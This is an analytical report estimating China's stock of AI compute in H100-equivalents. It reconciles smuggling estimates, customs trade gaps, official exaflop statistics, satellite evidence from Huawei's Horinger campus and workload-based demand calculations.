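The 2025 estimates differ partly because of the share of Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes roughly equal numbers of Hoppers and Blackwells, for an average of 1.71 H100e per chip. ChinaTalk's average is 1.44, equivalent to about 30% Blackwells. At that average, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips would come to 404,000 H100e instead of 480,000. The mix explains a little under half of the 2025 gap, and Epoch AI's higher chip count explains the rest.

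There is fairly good evidence that Blackwells make up a large share of smuggled chips. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip, and prosecutors say the diverted Supermicro servers included B200s. Megaspeed's missing chips also seem to be mostly Blackwells, but they are the least certain to have reached China.

A conversion error in the other direction inflates ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, even though CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s. Using 103,000 H100e for 2024 would lower the total from 452,000 to 415,000. The interval around the total is also too wide, because ChinaTalk adds the two years' lower limits together and does the same with the upper limits. Its interval for all accessible compute has the same problem, because it adds the limits of its parts.

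These three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for vendors and volumes. If journalists in 2024 misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates contain the same error.

### A test from trade records

Customs data provide evidence that doesn't depend on vendors or informants. Both countries should record goods that move from Malaysia to China, so a large difference between their records needs an explanation. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

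Smuggling could produce this pattern because the exporter bears the legal risk. A company that ships restricted servers out of Malaysia breaks US rules, and since 2025 it has also needed a Malaysian permit. Importers had much less reason to hide the same servers from Chinese customs in those years.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases imply prices of about $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, at which the missing $3.2 billion would buy 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. If importers declared Chinese resale prices, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, the same sum would buy 90,000 to 140,000. These chips should not be added to the 660,000, because many may also appear in the diversion cases or on the Chinese market.

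Malaysia has a large server industry, and some of its exports to China are lawful. According to TrendForce, Supermicro's factory in the state of Johor can make up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles racks there. Lawful production explains why China imports Malaysian servers, but it doesn't explain why Malaysia fails to record the exports.

Shipping through a third place could explain both. Customs agencies usually list imports by the country where the goods were made, while an exporter may list only the next stop. If a company sends a server made in Malaysia to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* describes a similar effect in US-China trade, where goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally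 pushed American import figures above China's reported exports.

Differences in classification could also matter. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the broad customs heading for computers covers both cheap laptops and Nvidia's most expensive servers. If Malaysian officials record a rack as computer parts and Chinese officials record it as a server, the comparison will miss the export. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, but those costs are far too small to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

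The trade gap is therefore moderate evidence of large-scale smuggling, but a poor guide to the exact amount. Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong would be a useful check. If they rose by about $3 billion under the same heading, rerouting would explain most of the gap, though some of the rerouted servers could still contain restricted chips. Prices per server would help distinguish servers with restricted chips from ordinary ones.

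### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, is the only one of the three defendants in the Supermicro case to have pleaded guilty. His plea on 8 October covered four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges. In March, prosecutors described the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, as a fugitive. They have not charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three men.

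Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but weaker evidence of its volume, because admitting to a conspiracy doesn't establish that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China. The stated minimum of $510 million is worth about 29,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion, a fifth of the 141,000 in its list. But prosecutors allege that most of the company's servers went to China, so Epoch AI uses half of the $2.5 billion as its lower limit.

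The Megaspeed evidence remains disputed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang said Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes.

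Huang's general admission should barely change the estimate, since analysts already assumed some smuggling and he gave no quantity. His statement about Megaspeed deserves some weight because Nvidia inspected the sites, but Nvidia has a commercial and legal interest in the answer. The refusal to open boxes is evidence against his statement, but it doesn't show where the missing chips went. Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 chips still looks reasonable.

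C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for smuggled chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that the buyers included universities on US blacklists. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

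At the prices in the Supermicro case, $13.4 million would buy about 760 H100e, or roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. This is weak evidence about the total, because private companies don't have to publish tenders and C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly. The purchases show that restricted chips reached final users, which diversion cases often can't establish.

Seizures are also small. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officers took 72 servers in June, worth about 13 million US dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. Together they would come to about 1,400 H100e. Officials said only that the servers were bound for other parts of Asia, and the seized chips never entered China's stock.

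### What would change the estimate

Better evidence on the two largest cases would change the diversion estimate substantially. The table varies one assumption at a time in the simple calculation above, which starts from 610,000 H100e.

| Assumption | Diversion total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Only $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China | 370,000 |
| All $2.5 billion reached China | 720,000 |
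| None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 430,000 |
| All 50,000 reached China | 790,000 |
| Public cases cover 50% of diverted compute | 310,000 |
| Public cases cover 10% | 1.5 million |

Liaw's trial could supply shipment records for the Supermicro servers. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court has moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Serial numbers from Megaspeed's data centres would help more because they could show whether the missing chips are still in South-East Asia.

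Congress may obtain other records sooner. A Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Letters that name quantities or destinations would be far more useful for estimating smuggled chips than letters that only express concern.

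Malaysia's government could help resolve the trade gap. In November a deputy minister said it would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Nvidia could also provide data from Fleet Intelligence, a system that Huang said can help locate its chips. Even a random sample of chips sold in the region would give analysts a measured rate of diversion in place of one borrowed from tax evasion.

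Using 2025's flow as a placeholder for 2026 adds another 480,000 H100e, but Epoch AI noted in April that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling. The threefold rise in the mainland price of H200 servers by October is consistent with tighter supply, but stronger demand could also have caused it.

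## Adding up the compute inside China and checking the total

ChinaTalk divides owned compute into 463,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 of domestic production and 452,000 of smuggled chips. These add up to 1.82 million H100e, just under two thirds of its total for all accessible compute.

The smuggling figure is the easiest to improve. ChinaTalk treated every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, and correcting this lowers the sum to 1.78 million. Using Epoch AI's 660,000 for smuggled chips instead raises it to 2.03 million. Epoch AI's figure is probably the better central estimate, because Epoch AI had more evidence about which chips smugglers moved. However, its method of averaging two estimates pushes the median up, and a more cautious 590,000 gives a sum of 1.96 million.

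Epoch AI's statements imply similar totals. It calls its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The same report describes the known smuggling cases, 282,000 H100e, as a quarter of what China had legally imported or made. That would put legal and domestic chips at 1.13 million, and adding the 660,000 brings the total to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's ownership data also give Chinese companies a little over 1 million H100e from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Adding the smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's 203,000 H100e for the smaller Chinese designers brings that total to about 1.9 million. These sums share many inputs, so their agreement is mostly a check on the arithmetic.

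All of them refer roughly to the end of 2025, and the Huawei count may be too low even for that date. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites Epoch AI sales data showing 907,000 Ascend 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, compared with 650,000 in ChinaTalk's tally. One quarter can hardly account for all 257,000 extra chips, since Epoch AI's model has only 430,000 for all of 2026. At an even pace, about 108,000 of those would fall in the first quarter. If the other 149,000 extra chips date from 2025 or earlier, they add about 115,000 H100e to the year-end stock.

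### Combining the ranges

Adding up the lower limits and the upper limits of the three owned components separately, as ChinaTalk does for its full total, gives a range of 1.1 million to 3.0 million H100e. With Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the range is 1.2 million to 3.3 million.

That range is right only if the errors move together perfectly. A common shortcut for independent errors squares the distance from each median to its limit, adds the squares and takes the square root:

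combined distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)

The table applies this in thousands of H100e.

| Component | Median | Distance down to lower limit | Distance up to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463 | 68 | 107 |
| Domestic production | 904 | 344 | 196 |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660 | 370 | 940 |
| Total, if independent | 2,027 | 510 | 966 |

The 90% interval is therefore about 1.5 million to 3.0 million H100e. A Monte Carlo simulation is more exact because each component can have its own lopsided distribution. If smuggling follows a lognormal distribution and the other two components follow bell curves with a different width on each side, both limits fall within about 0.1 million of the shortcut's. The range of 1.2 million to 3.3 million would contain about 97% of the simulated results instead of 90%.

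Smuggling accounts for about 95% of the sum of squares for the upper limit. Perfect knowledge of legal imports would raise the lower limit by only about 5,000 H100e. A better estimate of smuggling would narrow the total most, followed by a better estimate for Huawei.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Some Ascends contain smuggled memory, so if smuggling is easier than analysts think, both smuggled chips and domestic production will be higher than estimated. But a company that gets enough Ascends has less reason to buy smuggled Nvidia chips, so higher domestic production also tends to reduce smuggling. The next table shows approximate results for different correlations, where 1 means the errors move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

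| Assumption about the errors | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| Smuggling and domestic production correlated at −0.5 | 1.65–2.8 |
| All independent | 1.5–3.0 |
| All correlated at 0.5 | 1.4–3.1 |
| All correlated at 1 | 1.2–3.3 |

Epoch AI faced the same problem on a smaller scale when it split 2025 into three periods to model the resale market. With independent draws for each period, the errors would have cancelled out and made the estimate for the year look more certain than it was, so Epoch AI added a random shock that all three periods shared.

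Treating the components' errors as independent is a reasonable default because some of the plausible correlations are positive and others negative. A bigger worry is that the interval for a single component may be too narrow. ChinaTalk's upper limit for domestic production is only 22% above its central figure, and the possible correction to the 910C count would use up more than half of that margin.

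### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is just over 5%, but it leaves out smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers. Smuggled chips add 3.3 percentage points and the smaller designers' chips add one more, based on a world stock of about 20 million H100e, which brings China's share to 9% to 10%.

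Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the method behind Epoch AI's separate figure of about 10% since 2022. The method uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where chips ended up. The match is encouraging, but the two shares may cover periods that end on different dates, and a smuggled server can be missing from customs records or listed under the wrong country.

ChinaTalk's "more than an eighth" includes chips abroad. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a higher figure, citing Epoch AI estimates of roughly 15% for China and 70% for the United States. Epoch AI has since said that the share of the world's leading chips owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

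Even the 2.03 million total is well under half of what Google holds. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Google and four other American companies together held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

### Official capacity figures

The Chinese government publishes its own total for national computing power in exaflops, each equal to a billion billion operations per second. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 exaflops (1.59 million petaflops) for the end of 2025. The industry ministry announced 1,882 exaflops for the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

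An English text of the ministry's March statement from GMT8 Press labels the figure FP16, meaning 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. The Xinhua reporters 周 and 唐 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, give the same label for June. An H100 reaches 0.989 petaflops in that format, so:

1,590,000 petaflops ÷ 0.989 = about 1.61 million H100e

The table extends the series. Its first figure comes from Gu (2025), *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, and its latest from 周 and 赵 (2026), *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. 周 and 赵 also report growth of 146% in a year, which implies the figure for September 2025.

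| End of | Exaflops | H100e at 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The last quarter of 2025 looks odd. Capacity rose by about 536 exaflops, twice the rise of the quarter before and nearly twice that of the quarter after. The increase equals about 540,000 H100e, roughly Huawei's output for 2025. Tao reports that the research firm IDC had expected capacity to reach only 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. Perhaps the National Data Administration counts more facilities than the ministry did, and the ministry later adopted the wider count. If so, part of the official growth over the past year comes from counting more facilities rather than adding chips.

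Neither agency says in its headline which machines it counts. Chinese compute statistics have long involved such choices. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), a Chinese state think tank report translated by CSET, put the country's total computing power at 135 exaflops. Its estimate of general-purpose compute included servers but not PCs or phones. Today's AI figure may include modest graphics cards that ChinaTalk's tally omits, and it may leave out smuggled chips whose owners prefer not to report them.

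The largest downward adjustment is also the least relevant to AI. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that 1,882 exaflops would shrink to between 120 and 230 on the standard used by the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 tests machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI mostly doesn't. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so 1,882 exaflops of H100s would count as about 127 on the Top500 standard. The same conversion would shrink American AI compute just as much.

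Other doubts about the official total deserve more weight:

- Nvidia's data sheets often quote a speed that assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, which doubles the ordinary figure. If officials added up those speeds, 1,590 exaflops would be only about 0.8 million H100e.
- 周 and 唐 report that 71.4% of the capacity in the country's computing facilities had equipment installed. If the exaflop total counts what the buildings are designed to hold, a similar deduction would cut the year-end figure to about 1.15 million H100e. If it counts installed machines, no deduction is necessary.
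- Officials can observe only part of what they count. In December 2025 a national test platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops and dispatch work to 96,000, according to 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. Those amounts are 54% and 6% of the year-end total.

Coverage has since improved. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July that a live database covered 70% of national computing resources (IT之家, *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%*, 2026).

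Idle chips still count toward the total because they are part of the owned stock, but low usage matters when comparing that stock with workloads. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the state think tank CAICT, says that use varies widely between AI computing centres, especially those built by local governments and state-owned platforms.

Taken at face value, the official figure of 1.61 million H100e is within the bottom-up interval, near its lower end. If the government misses most smuggled chips, it is fairer to compare its figure with ChinaTalk's total for legal and domestic chips, which is lower, at 1.37 million. Both comparisons support a stock of 1.5 million to 2 million at the end of 2025 better than one of 3 million, which would mean officials had missed nearly half of the country's AI compute. But there are too many open questions about definitions to use the official figure to choose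 between estimates that are closer together.

### What one data centre shows

Satellite images offer evidence that doesn't depend on company or government statistics. Cottier and Bye used them to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They put its compute at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

They worked from heat. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof limits how much computing the building can support. The estimate has four steps:

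1. Cottier and Bye identified which buildings could hold AI servers. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they excluded them. That left four buildings.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs of operation. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured fringes around the fans suggest that the blades were turning when the satellite took the picture. Three buildings appeared to be running by August 2026.
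4. They inferred the chips from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

The buildings are probably not full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its data centre directory, applies the surrounding district's reported rack occupancy of about 76%. This gives 170 megawatts for the three running buildings, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment.

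The directory also shows how quickly a site can grow. Horinger had about 19,000 H100e from June 2025 until the following spring, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects 104,000 when the fourth building opens, probably in late December. The right figure to compare with a national total for the end of 2025 is therefore 19,000, which is less than 1% of 2.03 million.

Horinger is useful for testing the lowest production estimates. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. The 910Cs at Horinger would be more than half of that, and Cottier and Bye think two other sites, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, are each probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger. Three campuses of this size could hold over 300,000 910Cs. Some of those chips date from 2024 or early 2026, but Huawei would still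 have had to make far more than the official estimated.

Horinger is much less useful for choosing between estimates of 650,000 and 907,000 910Cs. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's sales estimates to infer which chips were inside, so their finding that the site holds 11% of all 910Cs is partly circular. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Cooling towers can also be oversized, which is one reason the upper limit for the site is nearly four times the lower one.

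One campus also can't give a national total. China would need about 25 campuses the size of Horinger to hold 2 million H100e, but Cottier and Bye found only two sites likely to match it. Most of the stock must be in smaller or undiscovered data centres, unless the national estimate is far too high. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and coverage is limited. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several tools for verifying data centres.

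Local statistics allow one more rough check. 廉 (2026) reported in June that Hohhot had more than 125,000 petaflops of computing power, 96% of it for AI. At 16-bit speed, the AI share is about 121,000 H100e. Huawei's campus would have supplied a third of that at the time, which is plausible because other operators have large data centres there. The other two thirds of the city's official total remain unchecked.

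### Broken and retired chips

Like ChinaTalk's total, the 2.03 million makes no deduction for failed chips. A better estimate would apply a survival rate to each year's purchases:

working stock = the sum, over all years, of compute added × share still working

No public source gives a reliable failure rate for chips in China, so the best available approach is to try several rates. Weighted by compute, the average chip was about a year old at the end of 2025, because most of the Ascends and smuggled Blackwells arrived that year. Permanently losing 5% of chips a year would remove about 110,000 H100e from the 2.03 million, and losing 10% would remove about 210,000.

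Smuggled chips could fail faster if engineers from outside Nvidia can't repair them well, which ChinaTalk considers an open question. Even if a fifth of them failed every year, the stock would shrink by only about 100,000 H100e, far less than the uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled in.

Owners also retire working chips when newer ones do the same job using less electricity. This should happen more slowly in China than in the United States, because replacements are scarce. A company that no longer wants its A100s can probably sell them to another Chinese company, which keeps them in the national stock.

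### Bringing the total up to late 2026

The estimates in the preceding sections give a rough idea of how much compute China added during 2026.

| Source | H100e added in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 630,000 to 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 105,000 to 180,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 30,000 to 110,000 |
| Smuggled chips, if 2025's rate continued | 480,000 |
| Total | 1.25 million to 1.65 million |

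Adding this to 2.03 million gives 3.3 million to 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2026. Losses of 5% a year would reduce this to between 3.0 million and 3.4 million. These ranges are not 90% intervals, because they leave out the uncertainty in the starting stock and use a single number for smuggling. Some of Huawei's chips will also leave the factory too late to be running by December.

The official series grew at a similar pace. Adding three quarters of the year's additions would put the bottom-up estimate of the stock at 3.0 million to 3.3 million H100e at the end of September, before losses. The government's figure of 2,592 exaflops is equivalent to 2.6 million H100e, between 10% and 20% less. The official figure was about 20% below the bottom-up estimate at the end of 2025, so the gap has not widened.

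China's share of world compute has probably still fallen. The compute China added from all sources would equal only 5% to 7% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone in 2026.

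## Estimating demand from workloads

Analysts can also estimate China's compute by calculating how many chips its AI services and training runs would use. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published an estimate of this kind by Nick Corvino, who arrived at 2.8 million H100e. This was close to the supply total his colleague had published the day before, and the two did not share their numbers until both had finished.

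His calculation has four steps:

1. Inference would keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Corvino assumes that chips deployed for inference are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000.
2. Training uses about 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumes that training clusters run for four months a year and are 80% busy while they run, which gives 2,336 usable hours per chip. China therefore needs 298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000.
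3. Together, inference and training need about 558,000 H100e, which he calls the minimum installed base.
4. He assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the whole stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies everything before it by five, including the errors.

### The inference workloads

| Workload | H100e running continuously | Basis |
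|---|---|---|
| Enterprise use | 50,000 | 40% of estimated US use |
| Government surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 | Judgement |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | Judgement |
| Casual chatbot users | 1,000 | 300 million people at 1,000 tokens a day |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users, foreign users and video generation | 111,000 | Remainder of the 237,000 |

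The enterprise figure starts from American data. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes) a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Corvino assumes each organisation used only the threshold amount, which gives roughly 290 trillion tokens a year. Corvino also assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so this workload would need 41,000 H100e.

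He then adds rough guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and companies' internal use. His Chinese figure implies an American total of about 125,000 H100e, so the guesses make up about two thirds of it. The 40% ratio is also a judgement, based on the shallower use of AI in Chinese business software. He thinks the Chinese figure could be between 20,000 and 70,000.

Corvino's estimate for casual users shows that the model does not convert tokens to chips at a single rate. Three hundred million people using 1,000 tokens a day use 300 billion tokens daily, which would need nearly 16,000 H100e at 0.8 million tokens an hour each. To get 1,000 H100e, Corvino must have used a rate about 16 times as high. Short queries to small models may justify the higher rate, but the same number of tokens can require very different numbers of chips even within one estimate.

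Official user numbers are of little help in estimating compute demand. CNNIC, China's internet registry, counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, including people who had tried an AI feature once, and more than 700 million by mid-2026. If the extra 100 million were all casual users, they would add only about 330 H100e at Corvino's rate.

### Training hours

The estimate of training demand starts from the model DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that training it took 2.788 million hours on H800s, each of which counts as one H100e. Corvino thinks Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute, so he multiplies this figure by 1.5 to get about 4.2 million H100e-hours.

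He then allows for five major labs that each do several large runs a year, ten mid-sized labs, and five state or military-linked developers. He also includes video and image models, simulations for self-driving cars, and about 50 million hours of research. The total of 298 million hours equals about 71 runs of DeepSeek-V3's adjusted size.

Training runs have since grown. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the run took about 1.7 million accelerator-days, probably on chips similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. At 0.34 H100e per chip, that is about 14 million H100e-hours, more than three times the adjusted figure for DeepSeek-V3.

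The compute for a final run also excludes trial models, data tests and later rounds of training. Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's compute. LongCat's programme could therefore have used 70 million H100e-hours or more. Just over four programmes of that size would use up the 298 million H100e-hours that Corvino allows for the whole country.

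Some of this growth comes from less efficient hardware, because the same training run can take more H100e-hours on Chinese chips. Cunningham modelled a run the size of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, or about five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. That is roughly 30 million H100e-hours on Huawei's chips and 15 million on Nvidia's. The run would use about twice as much nominal compute on Huawei's chips partly because they spend more time waiting for each other and recovering from failures.

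Corvino's training figure may be reasonable for 2025, but it is probably too low for 2026. In his model, doubling the figure would add 128,000 H100e to the minimum installed base and 640,000 to the final total.

### Counting idle chips twice

The 558,000 H100e in the third step already include a large allowance for idle chips, since only about 271,000 H100e are running on average. Of the idle chips, 194,000 H100e are for inference and 94,000 are for training. The training chips in use average 34,000 H100e over the year (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year).

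Corvino defines the 20% as the share of every chip China has bought that is doing anything at a given moment. By that definition, it should divide the compute that is running:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = about 1.4 million H100e

This is a recalculation from Corvino's inputs, not a figure he published. His own total of 2.8 million would mean that just under 10% of the fleet was working, which is below the 10% to 30% range he considers plausible.

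The original division would be correct if the 20% meant the share of chips that owners have put into service, with the other 80% in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Corvino mentions all three, and rapid buying does leave many chips not yet in service. But his list also includes training hardware that sits idle between runs, which he has already allowed for in the second step.

An 80% share is also hard to believe. If a country's stock triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, chips would have to wait almost 18 months between purchase and use for only 20% to be in service. In their study of Huawei's Horinger campus, Cottier and Bye allowed four months between sale and use. With that delay, about 69% of the stock would be in service, and the 558,000 would imply a total of only 0.8 million H100e. Hoarding could lengthen the average delay, though probably not to 18 months.

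One could also treat the 20% as a crude allowance for workloads that Corvino missed. It would then be a guess about demand and couldn't be used to estimate how many chips are idle.

The choice of utilisation rate matters about as much as the choice of what to divide.

| Share of the whole fleet in use | Minimum installed base ÷ share (original) | Running compute ÷ share (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
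| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Corvino warns that a change of one percentage point in the rate moves his total by about 186,000 H100e, which is the average over the range from 10% to 30%. Moving from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 510,000, compared with only 64,000 from 29% to 30%. An error in the rate therefore changes the total much more if the true rate is low.

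No good national measurement exists to replace the 20%. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report, gives an operating rate of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities in June 2026. This looks like a mistranslation of the rack occupancy rate, which doesn't measure how much servers are used, since an installed server can sit idle.

The best evidence from a single company comes from DeepSeek's account of its own service in February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Over 24 hours, the service used an average of 227 servers and a peak of 278, so the average was 82% of the peak. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used its chatbot.

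That practice weakens the case for counting inference and training chips as separate pools. The 194,000 idle inference chips in Corvino's estimate could in principle supply far more than the 34,000 H100e that training needs on average. Large training runs are poorly suited to these chips because such runs need thousands of closely linked chips for weeks at a time, and Corvino notes that labs reserve their best chips for them. Experiments and much of the later training are easier to move to idle inference chips. If the workload figures are right, the minimum installed base is therefore somewhat lower than 558,000.

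### How many tokens China uses

Chinese officials now publish counts of tokens, which provide a separate check on the inference figure.

| Date | Tokens a day | Official source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
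| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT |

The March figure comes from Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration (Zhu, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives the administration's total for 2025, an average of 58 trillion tokens a day. This average is hard to reconcile with exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion, which would average only about 21 trillion. Even linear growth would average about 50 trillion. Either most of the increase came early in the year, or the annual total and the daily figures use different definitions.

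The two newest counts of China's daily token use differ by almost a factor of three, although both come from institutes of the industry ministry. CAICT published a figure of about 500 trillion on 23 October 2026, and eight days later CCID published one of more than 175 trillion for the same month. The larger figure has had more publicity. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) had already reported it in August, and Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave it as the latest figure on 17 November.

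The smaller number fits the earlier series better. Usage grew by 40% between December and March, and another 40% would have brought it to 196 trillion in June. Reaching 500 trillion would have required a 3.6-fold rise in three months. CAICT also puts June at nearly four times December's level, which implies at least 125 trillion for December, above the National Data Administration's 100 trillion. So CAICT was probably already counting more usage in December.

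The location of the computing is also unclear. Zhu describes the 140 trillion as usage in China, while *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, describes it as consumption of Chinese models. A Chinese model running on a server in Texas would belong in the second count but not the first. BOFIT also says the 40% rise took a year, but it took three months.

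### From tokens to chips

At 0.8 million tokens an hour, one H100e handles 19.2 million tokens a day. At that rate, the 140 trillion tokens a day China processed in March would need about 7.3 million H100e running continuously. That is 31 times Corvino's 237,000 and more than three times the central estimate of China's total stock at the end of 2025. Processing 500 trillion tokens a day would need 26 million H100e, more than the whole world had.

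Corvino's rate must be too low for much of this traffic. In the February 2025 disclosure, DeepSeek's service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion in 24 hours. Its 227 servers had eight H800s each, so each chip handled an average of 17.8 million tokens an hour, 22 times Corvino's rate. The written tokens alone averaged 3.9 million per chip per hour.

Cunningham cites a later test in which a rack of 72 GB300s could process about 79 billion tokens a day. That comes to about 18 million tokens per H100e-hour, almost the same as DeepSeek's rate, though the test used short prompts and a different model.

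Several things can make the rate higher or lower.

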